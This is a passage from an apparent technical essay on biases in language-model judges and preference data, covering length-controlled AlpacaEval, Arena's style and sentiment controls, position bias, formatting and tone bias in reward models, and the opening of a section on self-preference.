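If longer replies win partly because of a bias, a leaderboard could try to subtract its effect. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's replies with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The paper tries to estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' replies were equally long.

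They first fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(m + φ × tanh(d/s) + i)

Here logistic(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The other terms are:

- m, the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline.
- d, the difference in length between the two replies, which they divide by s, the standard deviation of those differences.
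- φ, a number fitted for each model, which says how strongly length is associated with winning.
- i, an adjustment for how hard each instruction is for the baseline and how much that affects the model.

The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a huge difference in length affects the prediction little more than a large one. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues remove the length term by setting the length difference d to zero, then average the predicted win rates over all 805 instructions.

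For example, suppose m + i is −0.5, φ is 1, and a reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76, so the total is 0.26 and the predicted chance of winning is 56.5%. Without the length term, the chance is 37.8%, so the model looks slightly better than the baseline only because its reply is longer.

The correction was tested on models prompted to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model, compared with its own normal replies, won 22.9% of the time when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After the correction, those figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The gap narrowed less for some other models, such as Claude 2.1, whose win rate ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% before the correction and from 18.2% to 30.3% after. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model that tries to be brief can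 leave out something useful.

The correction also changed the ranking. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Open models trained on preferences lost the most. Dubois and colleagues suggest that those models had exploited the judge's preference for length, since their developers may have used AlpacaEval as a target.

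Correcting the judge's scores for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The increase suggests that the judge rewarded length more than Arena's voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias, because those voters may have had one too.

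A developer could try to cheat by cutting short the replies that were going badly. The formula would then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's corrected score. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk by adding a small penalty for large values of φ, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model's weakness first and to length only afterwards.

### Arena's style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024, applied a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS is the research group that started Chatbot Arena, now Arena. It added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for length and for the numbers of markdown lists, headers and bold phrases:

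P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z is a difference between the replies in one feature, and each γ is a coefficient that the program fits to the votes along with the strengths. To calculate z for length, LMSYS divides the difference by the total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

It then normalises the result so that the coefficients for different features are comparable. Dividing by the combined length of the two replies makes a 20-token difference count for more when the replies are short. Before normalisation, replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, and replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02.

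| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features in the formula, length has by far the largest coefficient. If two models are equally strong, one unit of normalised length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56.2%, while one unit of lists raises it to 50.8%. The coefficient for lists is much larger when the formula omits length. Long replies tend to contain more lists, so part of the apparent preference for lists was an association with length.

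The correction moved several well-known models. A lower number is a better rank.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length has the largest coefficient, but it does not account for all these changes. Correcting for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini down two places, while correcting for markdown alone moved it down five. Claude 3 Opus rose two places with the length correction and eight with the markdown correction. A coefficient gives the effect of one unit of difference, but how far a model moves also depends on how unusual its replies are and how close its rivals' scores are.

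Scale AI used the same approach a year later and also found large changes in the rankings. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Both models tended to write long replies.

### Removing credit for completeness

These corrections can also penalize replies that are longer because they are better. Suppose one model answers both halves of a two-part question in 200 words, and another answers only the first half in 100. Raters have good reason to prefer the first model, but if its replies are longer whenever they are more complete, the formula will attribute some of its wins to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make a reply both longer and better.

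Hu and colleagues collected human votes that help test the objection. They recruited 25 people from the technology industry to compare replies with AlpacaEval's usual references. The study also compared the replies with new references that GPT-4 wrote to a similar length. The table shows win rates for concise replies and for replies to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

| Replies | People, usual reference | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, reference of similar length |
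|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 53.5% | 42.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 46.6% | 40.6% | 43.2% |

Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns and conclude that the correction is unreliable because its results are so far from human preferences. I don't think that is a fair test. The correction is meant to estimate what would happen if the replies were equally long, so its results should differ from votes on replies of unequal length. The last column is a better comparison.

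Even by that standard, the objection is partly valid. The corrected scores are 6 to 22 points too high for the concise replies and 3 to 10 points too low for the detailed ones. People preferred GPT-4's detailed replies 58.9% of the time even when the reference was about as long, yet the correction cut the replies' win rate to 49.4%. The correction seems to have removed some credit the replies had earned for their content.

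The figures for concise replies probably overstate the problem. Hu and colleagues matched lengths in bands of 200 words, and the references in the shortest band averaged 146 words, so a 50-word reply would still have been compared with a much longer reference. The new references also differ from the usual ones in more than length, so the correction may not explain all of the gap.

Hu and colleagues recommend matching lengths before comparison instead of adjusting the scores afterwards. With references of similar length, the GPT-4 judge's win rates were within about two percentage points of the human ones for all three models. Matching avoids estimating the effect of length from the verdicts, but it requires a set of references for each range of lengths.

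Length matching can also hide differences in completeness. If a question has three parts, a 300-word reply that answers all of them is compared only with other replies of about 300 words, not with a 100-word reply that answers one. The complete reply gets credit for covering the other two parts only if the reply it is compared with missed them. To reward completeness without rewarding padding, someone has to decide which parts the user needed and check whether each reply covers them.

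## Position

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a reply because of where or when it appears. A person comparing two replies usually sees them side by side, while a language-model judge reads one before the other. Position bias is easier to test for than length bias because the replies only have to be swapped, not rewritten. Swapping them doesn't change which is better, so a judge that picks a different winner after the swap was wrong at least once.

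A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped doesn't prove position bias, though. A judge that decided by coin toss would change its verdict on about half of all pairs without favouring either position.

### Three measures

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use three measures to separate a lean from mere inconsistency:

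- Repetition stability shows how often a judge repeats itself. The researchers send the same prompt several times, take the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and average over prompts.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same result in both orders.
- Preference fairness shows the direction of any lean. It runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first reply to +1 for one that always picks the second, and 0 means no lean.

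Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same winner both times in 70 pairs, the first-shown reply both times in 22, and the second-shown reply both times in 8. Its position consistency is 70%. In each of the 70 consistent pairs, the winner was shown first once, so these pairs give the first-shown reply 70 wins. The 22 pairs where the judge always picked the first-shown reply add 44 wins, and the 8 where it always picked the second add none. The first-shown reply therefore wins 114 of 200 judgements, or 57%.

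The formula for preference fairness here reduces to subtracting one count from the other and dividing by the number of pairs: (8 − 22)/100, or −0.14. If the 30 inconsistent pairs had split 15–15, consistency would still be 70% but fairness would be 0. If all 30 had gone to the first-shown reply, it would have won 65% of judgements.

### Results for 15 judges

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software development benchmark. The study covers over 150,000 judgements, according to its abstract. Each judge compared replies from many models with those of a fixed opponent, in both orders. These are some of the results:

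| Judge | Benchmark | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4 | DevBench | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DevBench | 0.95 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | MT-Bench | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

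GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no overall preference for either position on MT-Bench, but on DevBench GPT-4 tended to favor the first reply and Claude the second. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that measurement to correct its judgments on another.

Shi and colleagues are mostly right to conclude from the high stability scores that the bias of capable judges isn't random variation, but some of the inconsistency probably is random. On MT-Bench, each judge ran each prompt three times and chose between two verdicts, so a stability of 0.95 means that two runs give different verdicts about 10% of the time. Claude 3 Opus preferred a different answer in 30% of pairs when the answers were swapped, so chance could account for roughly a third of those changes.

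Position matters most when the replies are close in quality. Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap by how far a model's win rate against the fixed opponent was from 50%, counting ties and inconsistent pairs as half a win. Judges were more consistent when the gap was larger. Reply length had little effect on consistency.

Part of the link with quality comes from how the study measures quality. Counting inconsistent pairs as half a win pulls the win rate towards 50%. If a judge is consistent on only 60% of a model's pairs, the win rate must be between 20% and 80%, so its gap from 50% can't exceed 30 points however good or bad the model is. The result is plausible, but this measure would have shown some relationship anyway.

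### Position bias in newer judges

Early LLM judges often changed their verdicts when the order of the responses changed. Norman and colleagues cite rates of 25% to 50% from earlier work, including *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2023) by Wang and colleagues. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites the original MT-Bench study for position bias of 25% to 75% in GPT-4 and Claude. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that the largest of three PaLM 2 models picked the same position in both orders on 18% of summary pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. When the largest model did this, it picked the summary shown first 94% of the time.

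More recent results are mixed. Soumik found position bias of 0.04 or less in all five judges and called it negligible, but that test used identical replies and allowed ties. The same judges were less consistent on real pairs from MT-Bench. Judging 400 pairs in both orders and counting disagreements as ties raised the number of ties from 12 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14 to 67 for Llama 3.3 70B. These increases imply that the five judges changed their verdicts on at least 8% to 18% of pairs, depending on the judge, though some of those changes may be random.

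Norman and colleagues report position bias above 0.10 for two widely used judges, Qwen 3 8B (0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125). The other 19 judges scored between 0.002 and 0.094. Both high scores may partly reflect ties, so the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped is easier to interpret. The table gives this share for MT-Bench and JudgeBench, which is harder for many judges.

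| Judge | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The two steadiest judges were even steadier on JudgeBench, while the weaker ones changed their verdicts two or three times as often. This fits the idea that position matters when a judge can't tell which reply is better. If so, whether two replies are too similar in quality to separate depends on the judge as well as the replies.

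The same models can also favor one position in other kinds of choice. In *PerSo* (2026), 15 models chose between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time, but Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

### Summaries of similar length and quality

Position can sway many verdicts when most pairs are closely matched. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles, with each summary held to about a tenth of its article's length. Four judges compared the summaries in both orders and had to name a winner each time. They picked the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

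The layout also affected which position the judge favoured. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't detect a difference in quality. But the pairs on which a judge changed its verdict were hardly more alike than the others; their average similarity scores were 0.876 and 0.868, respectively. However, those scores measure similarity in wording and meaning, and two similar summaries can still differ in one important fact. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, so the strongest judges of late 2026 may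 well change their verdicts less often.

### Order inside a rubric

Scoring one reply at a time avoids bias from the order of the replies, but the judge still reads a list of possible scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of that list affects the judge's scores in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* They gave six open-weight judges a five-point scale with a description of each score, and presented the list in ten orders so that each score appeared twice in each position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time.

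On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B picked each position close to 20% of the time. When a model gave several scores in response to one prompt, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.80 points out of 5.

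These shifts can change which reply scores highest. When Xu and colleagues compared scores from the usual 1-to-5 list with averages over the rearranged lists, the highest-scoring of four replies changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from broken ties rather than position bias, because a judge using whole numbers and one fixed list often gives two replies the same score, and averaging separates them.

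Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect, but averaging over different orders did more. Using three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human scores that using ten did, while running the usual order ten times gave only 8%. The improvement came mainly from the judges with a strong bias.

### Human voters

People seem to have a weaker position bias than early language-model judges. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second reply by 5.1 percentage points, but stronger models may have written more of the second replies. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, repeated a random 10% of comparisons with the replies swapped. Both the human raters and a language-model judge were over 90% consistent on average.

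In May 2026, Arena found a bias in the other direction, towards the model on the left, in votes from one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. It had been converting 10% of such chats since March. Voters in these comparisons also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns.

Arena corrected for both by adding a term for each to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as it does for length and formatting. With model A on the left, the formula becomes roughly

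P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b + γ₁d + γ₂s)

The strengths and the γ coefficients work as they do in style control, and d is 1 if the comparison began as a one-model chat and 0 otherwise. Arena doesn't say how it codes s, but a natural choice is 1 if only model A shares an organisation with the earlier turns, −1 if only model B does, and 0 otherwise. If γ₁ were 0.12, the left-hand model would win 53% of comparisons that began as one-model chats between equally strong models, and the formula would attribute the extra three percentage points to position instead of strength. Arena hasn't published the actual values.

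The organisation term probably matters more for the ranking. If each model appears equally often on the left and the right, the lean to the left roughly cancels out. The advantage from earlier turns doesn't cancel out, because a company whose models many visitors already use would benefit more often. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since a reply that matches the manner of earlier ones may be easier to follow, and the correction removes credit for that too.

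### Judging in both orders

The easiest precaution is to shuffle the order of the replies. Norman and colleagues found that one standard way of loading RewardBench put the better reply first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first reply would have scored 100%. Shuffling stops a judge's preference for one position from systematically helping one model, but individual verdicts can still be wrong.

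A more thorough method is to judge each pair twice:

1. Ask the judge to compare replies A and B, with A first.
2. Ask again with B first.
3. Keep the verdict if both runs pick the same reply, and call a tie if they don't.

This doubles the number of model calls. Soumik measured its effect on agreement with human labels on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, where one reply is always clearly better.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
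|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

All five judges improved on MT-Bench, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement was statistically significant. The method corrected 31 of its verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong. People had called 24% of these pairs ties, while four of the five judges called only 3% or 4% ties when they saw each pair in only one order. Turning disagreements into ties therefore often gave the right answer.

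On LLMBar, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The method declares a tie when the two runs disagree, and a tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so the second run can turn a correct first verdict into an error but can't fix a wrong one.

The discarded verdicts are less valuable than this suggests. When a judge picks the same position in both orders, one of its two verdicts is right, so a single run in a random order would be right half the time on such pairs. A leaderboard that counts a tie as half a win for each side therefore loses nothing on average by calling these pairs ties. A developer who needs a winner for every pair loses something, but a better prompt may help more than a second run. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its LLMBar accuracy to 87.0% with only one order. When Soumik added scoring criteria to that prompt and judged in both orders, accuracy was 78.0%.

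Another option is to let the judge call a tie. In the summary study, Zarei and colleagues found that when the judge gave only an overall verdict, offering "Equal" as an answer made results less consistent in six of eight settings, often because a judge named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", yet with the article first its inconsistent pairs rose from 53% to 70%.

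The option worked better when the judge assessed four criteria separately and first wrote an analysis of each summary. The combination cut inconsistent results by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without either step. But it didn't always beat a simple forced choice between the summaries. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 28% of pairs with a forced choice and the article first, and on 36% with the combined method.

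The combined method also produced far fewer winners. Judges picked the same summary in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called a tie both times in 51% to 67%. Some of those ties may be correct, but Zarei and colleagues collected no human votes, so the results can't show whether the judges became more accurate or just called more ties.

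## Formatting and tone

Formatting bias is a preference for formatting beyond what its usefulness justifies. A numbered list helps a customer keep their place in the four steps for returning a pair of boots, so a rater can reasonably prefer it. A bold "Returns Policy" heading adds nothing to a 19-word reply, so a rater who prefers the reply with the heading is showing formatting bias.

Tone raises the same problem. Warmth, enthusiasm and emoji may suit a conversation, but they don't make the return limit correct.

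### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik's formatting pairs cover 50 questions, ten in each of five subjects. The table gives each judge's bias score. A positive score means the judge preferred markdown to plain prose.

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Maths and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
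| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

For the two Gemini models and Claude, the overall scores are much larger than the scores for padding or position. Each single-subject score is rough because it comes from only ten pairs.

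The two answers in each pair had the same content, so even a score of +1.00 doesn't mean that a judge would overlook a mistake in an answer because it had a heading. In the maths test from *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, where only the wrong answers had a professional layout, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 91.2%. There was no comparison run without the layout, so some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes that the layout didn't cause.

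### Whether readers share the preference

The two annotators in Soumik's human check chose markdown 57% of the time on 30 pairs and recorded no ties. This gives a bias score of about +0.13, close to GPT-4o's.

The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the human rate could be as high as 70%, a bias score of +0.40. This score is well below the overall scores of the Gemini models and Claude but equal to Llama's. Llama scored higher on the 30 pairs alone, at +0.70, so this sample, or the order in which Llama saw the replies, may have favoured markdown.

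We also can't tell from the margin how much readers in general would favor markdown, since one annotator chose it 63% of the time and the other exactly half the time. The check is still a reason to suspect that three of the judges overvalue markdown.

The larger human check by Bharadwaj and colleagues produced a very different result from Soumik's. On their controlled pairs for lists, reward models chose the structured reply 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because participants were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which made formatting part of the standard. The questions and the rewriting method also differed.

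Ordinary votes also favor better-formatted replies, though those replies may have been better in other ways too. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared those labels with the votes in 10,000 Arena conversations from mid-2024. Its measure multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the replies differ on the trait. If the replies differed in structure in 80% of pairs and voters chose the more structured one in 60% of those, agreement beyond chance would be 0.2 and the result would be 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

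Structured formatting scored 0.17, the highest of all the traits, compared with 0.16 for verbosity and 0.11 for factual correctness. Anyone can see a bulleted list, but voters and Gemini may both miss a factual error, so these scores don't show that voters care more about layout than accuracy.

Findeis and colleagues also examined a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs. Structured formatting scored 0.22–0.23 for the experts, 0.25–0.26 for the non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. The model's preference was only slightly stronger than people's, a much smaller gap than in Soumik's check.

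Length could explain some of these results. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) controlled for length in an analysis of 29,347 replies that 1,396 people had rated out of 100. Among replies to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in lists and headings went with 1.93 more rating points, compared with 5.56 for length. People also tended to rate their chosen reply as more helpful when it had more lists and headings than the alternatives. The layout may have helped them, or it may only have made the whole reply seem better.

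### Bold text, lists and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined preferences for individual features of formatting and tone in existing preference data. Both human voters and GPT-4 favoured replies with bold text, lists, exclamation marks or an affirmative opening such as "Sure". Only GPT-4 favoured emoji and links. The preferred replies were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160 in the human data and 325 against 239 in the GPT-4 data. The human voters and GPT-4 judged different prompts and replies, so these data are weak evidence about which has the stronger preferences.

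Controlled pairs give better evidence about the models. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues took 200 replies that contained it and made a second version of each without it. The table shows how often each model preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
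|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

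GPT-4 Turbo favoured every feature. The other six, which are reward or similar preference models, mostly favoured bold text but differed on emoji and affirmative openings. A score far below 50% also shows bias. FsfairX chose the version with emoji only 15% of the time, so training a chat model on its scores would discourage emoji. The result for links is harder to interpret because removing a link can remove useful information.

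OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to reduce several other biases. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, so correcting a reward model for some biases evidently doesn't protect it from others.

Formatting can also reverse a close decision. Zhang and colleagues asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two replies correctly gave about 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the second. With bold text added to the first reply, GPT-4 preferred that one instead.

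### How little data can create a formatting bias

Zhang and colleagues then tested how many biased examples it takes to give a reward model a formatting bias:

1. They started with 71,600 preference pairs and deleted those containing the feature they wanted to test.
2. They added a small number of pairs in which the preferred reply had the feature and the rejected reply was the same text without it.
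3. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on the mixture and tested it on the controlled pairs.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Adding 0.70%, or at most about 500 pairs, was enough to produce a strong preference for either feature. For lists, about 100 pairs produced most of the effect.

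The design made the bias easy to teach because only the added pairs contained the feature, and the reply with the feature always won. In ordinary data, some formatted replies lose, so the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect. But Zhang and colleagues report that bold text appears in fewer than 2% of replies in their data. With a feature that rare, a few hundred one-sided examples could easily occur by accident.

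### Enthusiasm and emoji

In April 2025, Arena began correcting its rankings for tone with the method it already used for length and formatting. For this *sentiment control*, Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative (such as angry or sarcastic) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic). A program also counted emoji. Arena then added terms for tone and emoji to the Bradley-Terry formula.

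Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Once Arena controlled for tone as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Winning 64% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on the scale used for chess ratings. Even if tone caused only a tenth of that lead, its effect would be larger than the seven-point gap between Arena's top two text models in November 2026.

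Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational. It did not rewrite the same reply in different tones, so the enthusiastic replies may also have been better or longer, or come from stronger models. The adjusted ranking accounts for some of these differences, but not for the possibility that enthusiastic replies also tend to be more complete.

Arena also reports that positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena removed the formatting terms from the formula. This isn't good evidence that tone matters independently of formatting, because without those terms, the measured effect of tone can include the effect of formatting. Similarly, LMSYS's coefficient for lists rose when LMSYS left out length.

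Voters also favored very negative replies, which beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me". A model that answers such a request with insults is doing what the user asked, so by most standards its reply would be a good one.

This may help explain why *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports almost no correlation between human preference and either sentiment (0.017) or markers of politeness (−0.007). These correlations measure a steady trend from negative to positive, so they can miss a pattern in which raters prefer both extremes to the middle. Taste may also vary between groups. Findeis and colleagues found that raters in a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics preferred politer, less casual language than Arena's voters did.

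Language-model judges don't consistently reward enthusiasm either. GPT-4 Turbo favoured emoji and exclamation marks in Zhang and colleagues' test, but many judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study disfavoured emotional rewrites, including cheerful ones. Newer judges aren't clearly less biased overall. Across Lukassen and colleagues' twelve bias tests, a cue changed an average of 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for the median 2026 judge and 8.7 for GPT-4o.

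### When users' taste should count

One objection to correcting for formatting and tone is that users are entitled to like good layout and a friendly tone. This is right when the reader is the customer and the question is which reply they would rather receive. If a shop's customers vote for bullet points because they are easier to follow on a phone, the shop wants to know that, and a correction that removed this preference would make the results less useful.

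A language-model judge should favour layout only as much as the reply's readers do. A list can help customers find their place again after printing a label, but the judge doesn't need that help, so its own preference is useful only as a prediction of theirs. Raters also need to see the reply as customers will, because a text-message service might show markdown's asterisks instead of bold text.

The objection fails when votes are used to measure correctness. Suppose an accountant uses a public leaderboard to choose a model for tax questions. If two models are equally accurate but one writes tidier lists, voters may favor that one, and the accountant may wrongly conclude that it is more accurate on tax. The voters aren't at fault, because they weren't asked which model was more accurate.

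Public votes on model answers usually reflect both the layout of an answer and whether the voter thinks it is right. Correcting a ranking based on these votes for style doesn't make it a measure of accuracy, which requires a test with known answers.

### Reasoning first and removing the formatting

Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict can weaken formatting bias but doesn't remove it. In Soumik's test, this lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score from +0.76 to +0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from +0.68 to +0.49, though with only 50 pairs, some of each drop could be chance. The benefit mostly disappeared when Soumik combined step-by-step reasoning with scoring criteria, with Gemini scoring +0.74 and Claude +0.73.

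Asking judges to check their first verdict for bias may help more than warning them in advance. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, an advance warning about formatting bias slightly lowered the accuracy of all three judges on the maths problems. Checking the first verdict raised accuracy from 91.2% to 95.6% for Gemma 4 and by 0.8 to 2.0 points for the other two. The same check raised accuracy by about three to four points on science questions designed to test for a bias towards positive tone.

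Soumik recommends putting replies in the same format before judging them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but didn't test either. Converting both replies to plain text would stop a judge from rewarding bold text and headings, but it would leave length and tone unchanged. It could also make tables or code hard to read, which would penalise a reply that used them well. A developer who cares about both content and layout could have a judge compare plain-text versions for content, then ask readers which formatted version they find easier to use.

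To reduce formatting bias in reward models, Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from the training data, which eliminated 57% of it. The bias almost disappeared, but accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points.

One method for reducing formatting bias keeps the preference data and trains the reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, whose sum predicts which reply people preferred. A penalty reduces the correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or the number of lists, so the formatting score accounts for that part of the preference. The developer then uses only the quality score. This cut the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. A reward model corrected this way gives almost no credit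 for formatting, even where a numbered list would help the reader.

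## Self-preference

The shop from the boots example might use one model both to write its support replies and to compare them with a rival model's. If the model picks its own reply in 70 of 100 comparisons, its replies may be better. The model may also be bad at spotting its own mistakes, or it may favour its own writing for reasons unrelated to quality. Researchers have used "self-preference" for all three, and for two related effects.

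| What the judge does | Example | Is it a bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own better reply | Its reply gives the correct 30-day limit and the rival's gives 60 days | No |
| Chooses its own worse reply | The rival's reply gives the correct limit | Only if the judge is more lenient than it would be with another model's mistake |
| Favours models of its own family | A Qwen judge supports another Qwen model more than other judges do | Yes, if quality doesn't explain the extra support |
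| Reacts to a label naming the author | The judge scores a reply higher when told that it wrote it | Yes |

A judge's preference for its own replies is deserved when they are better than the alternatives and undeserved when they are worse. Most of the dispute since 2024 has been about how much of the measured preference is undeserved, and how much of the undeserved part is related to authorship.

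### Recognition and familiarity

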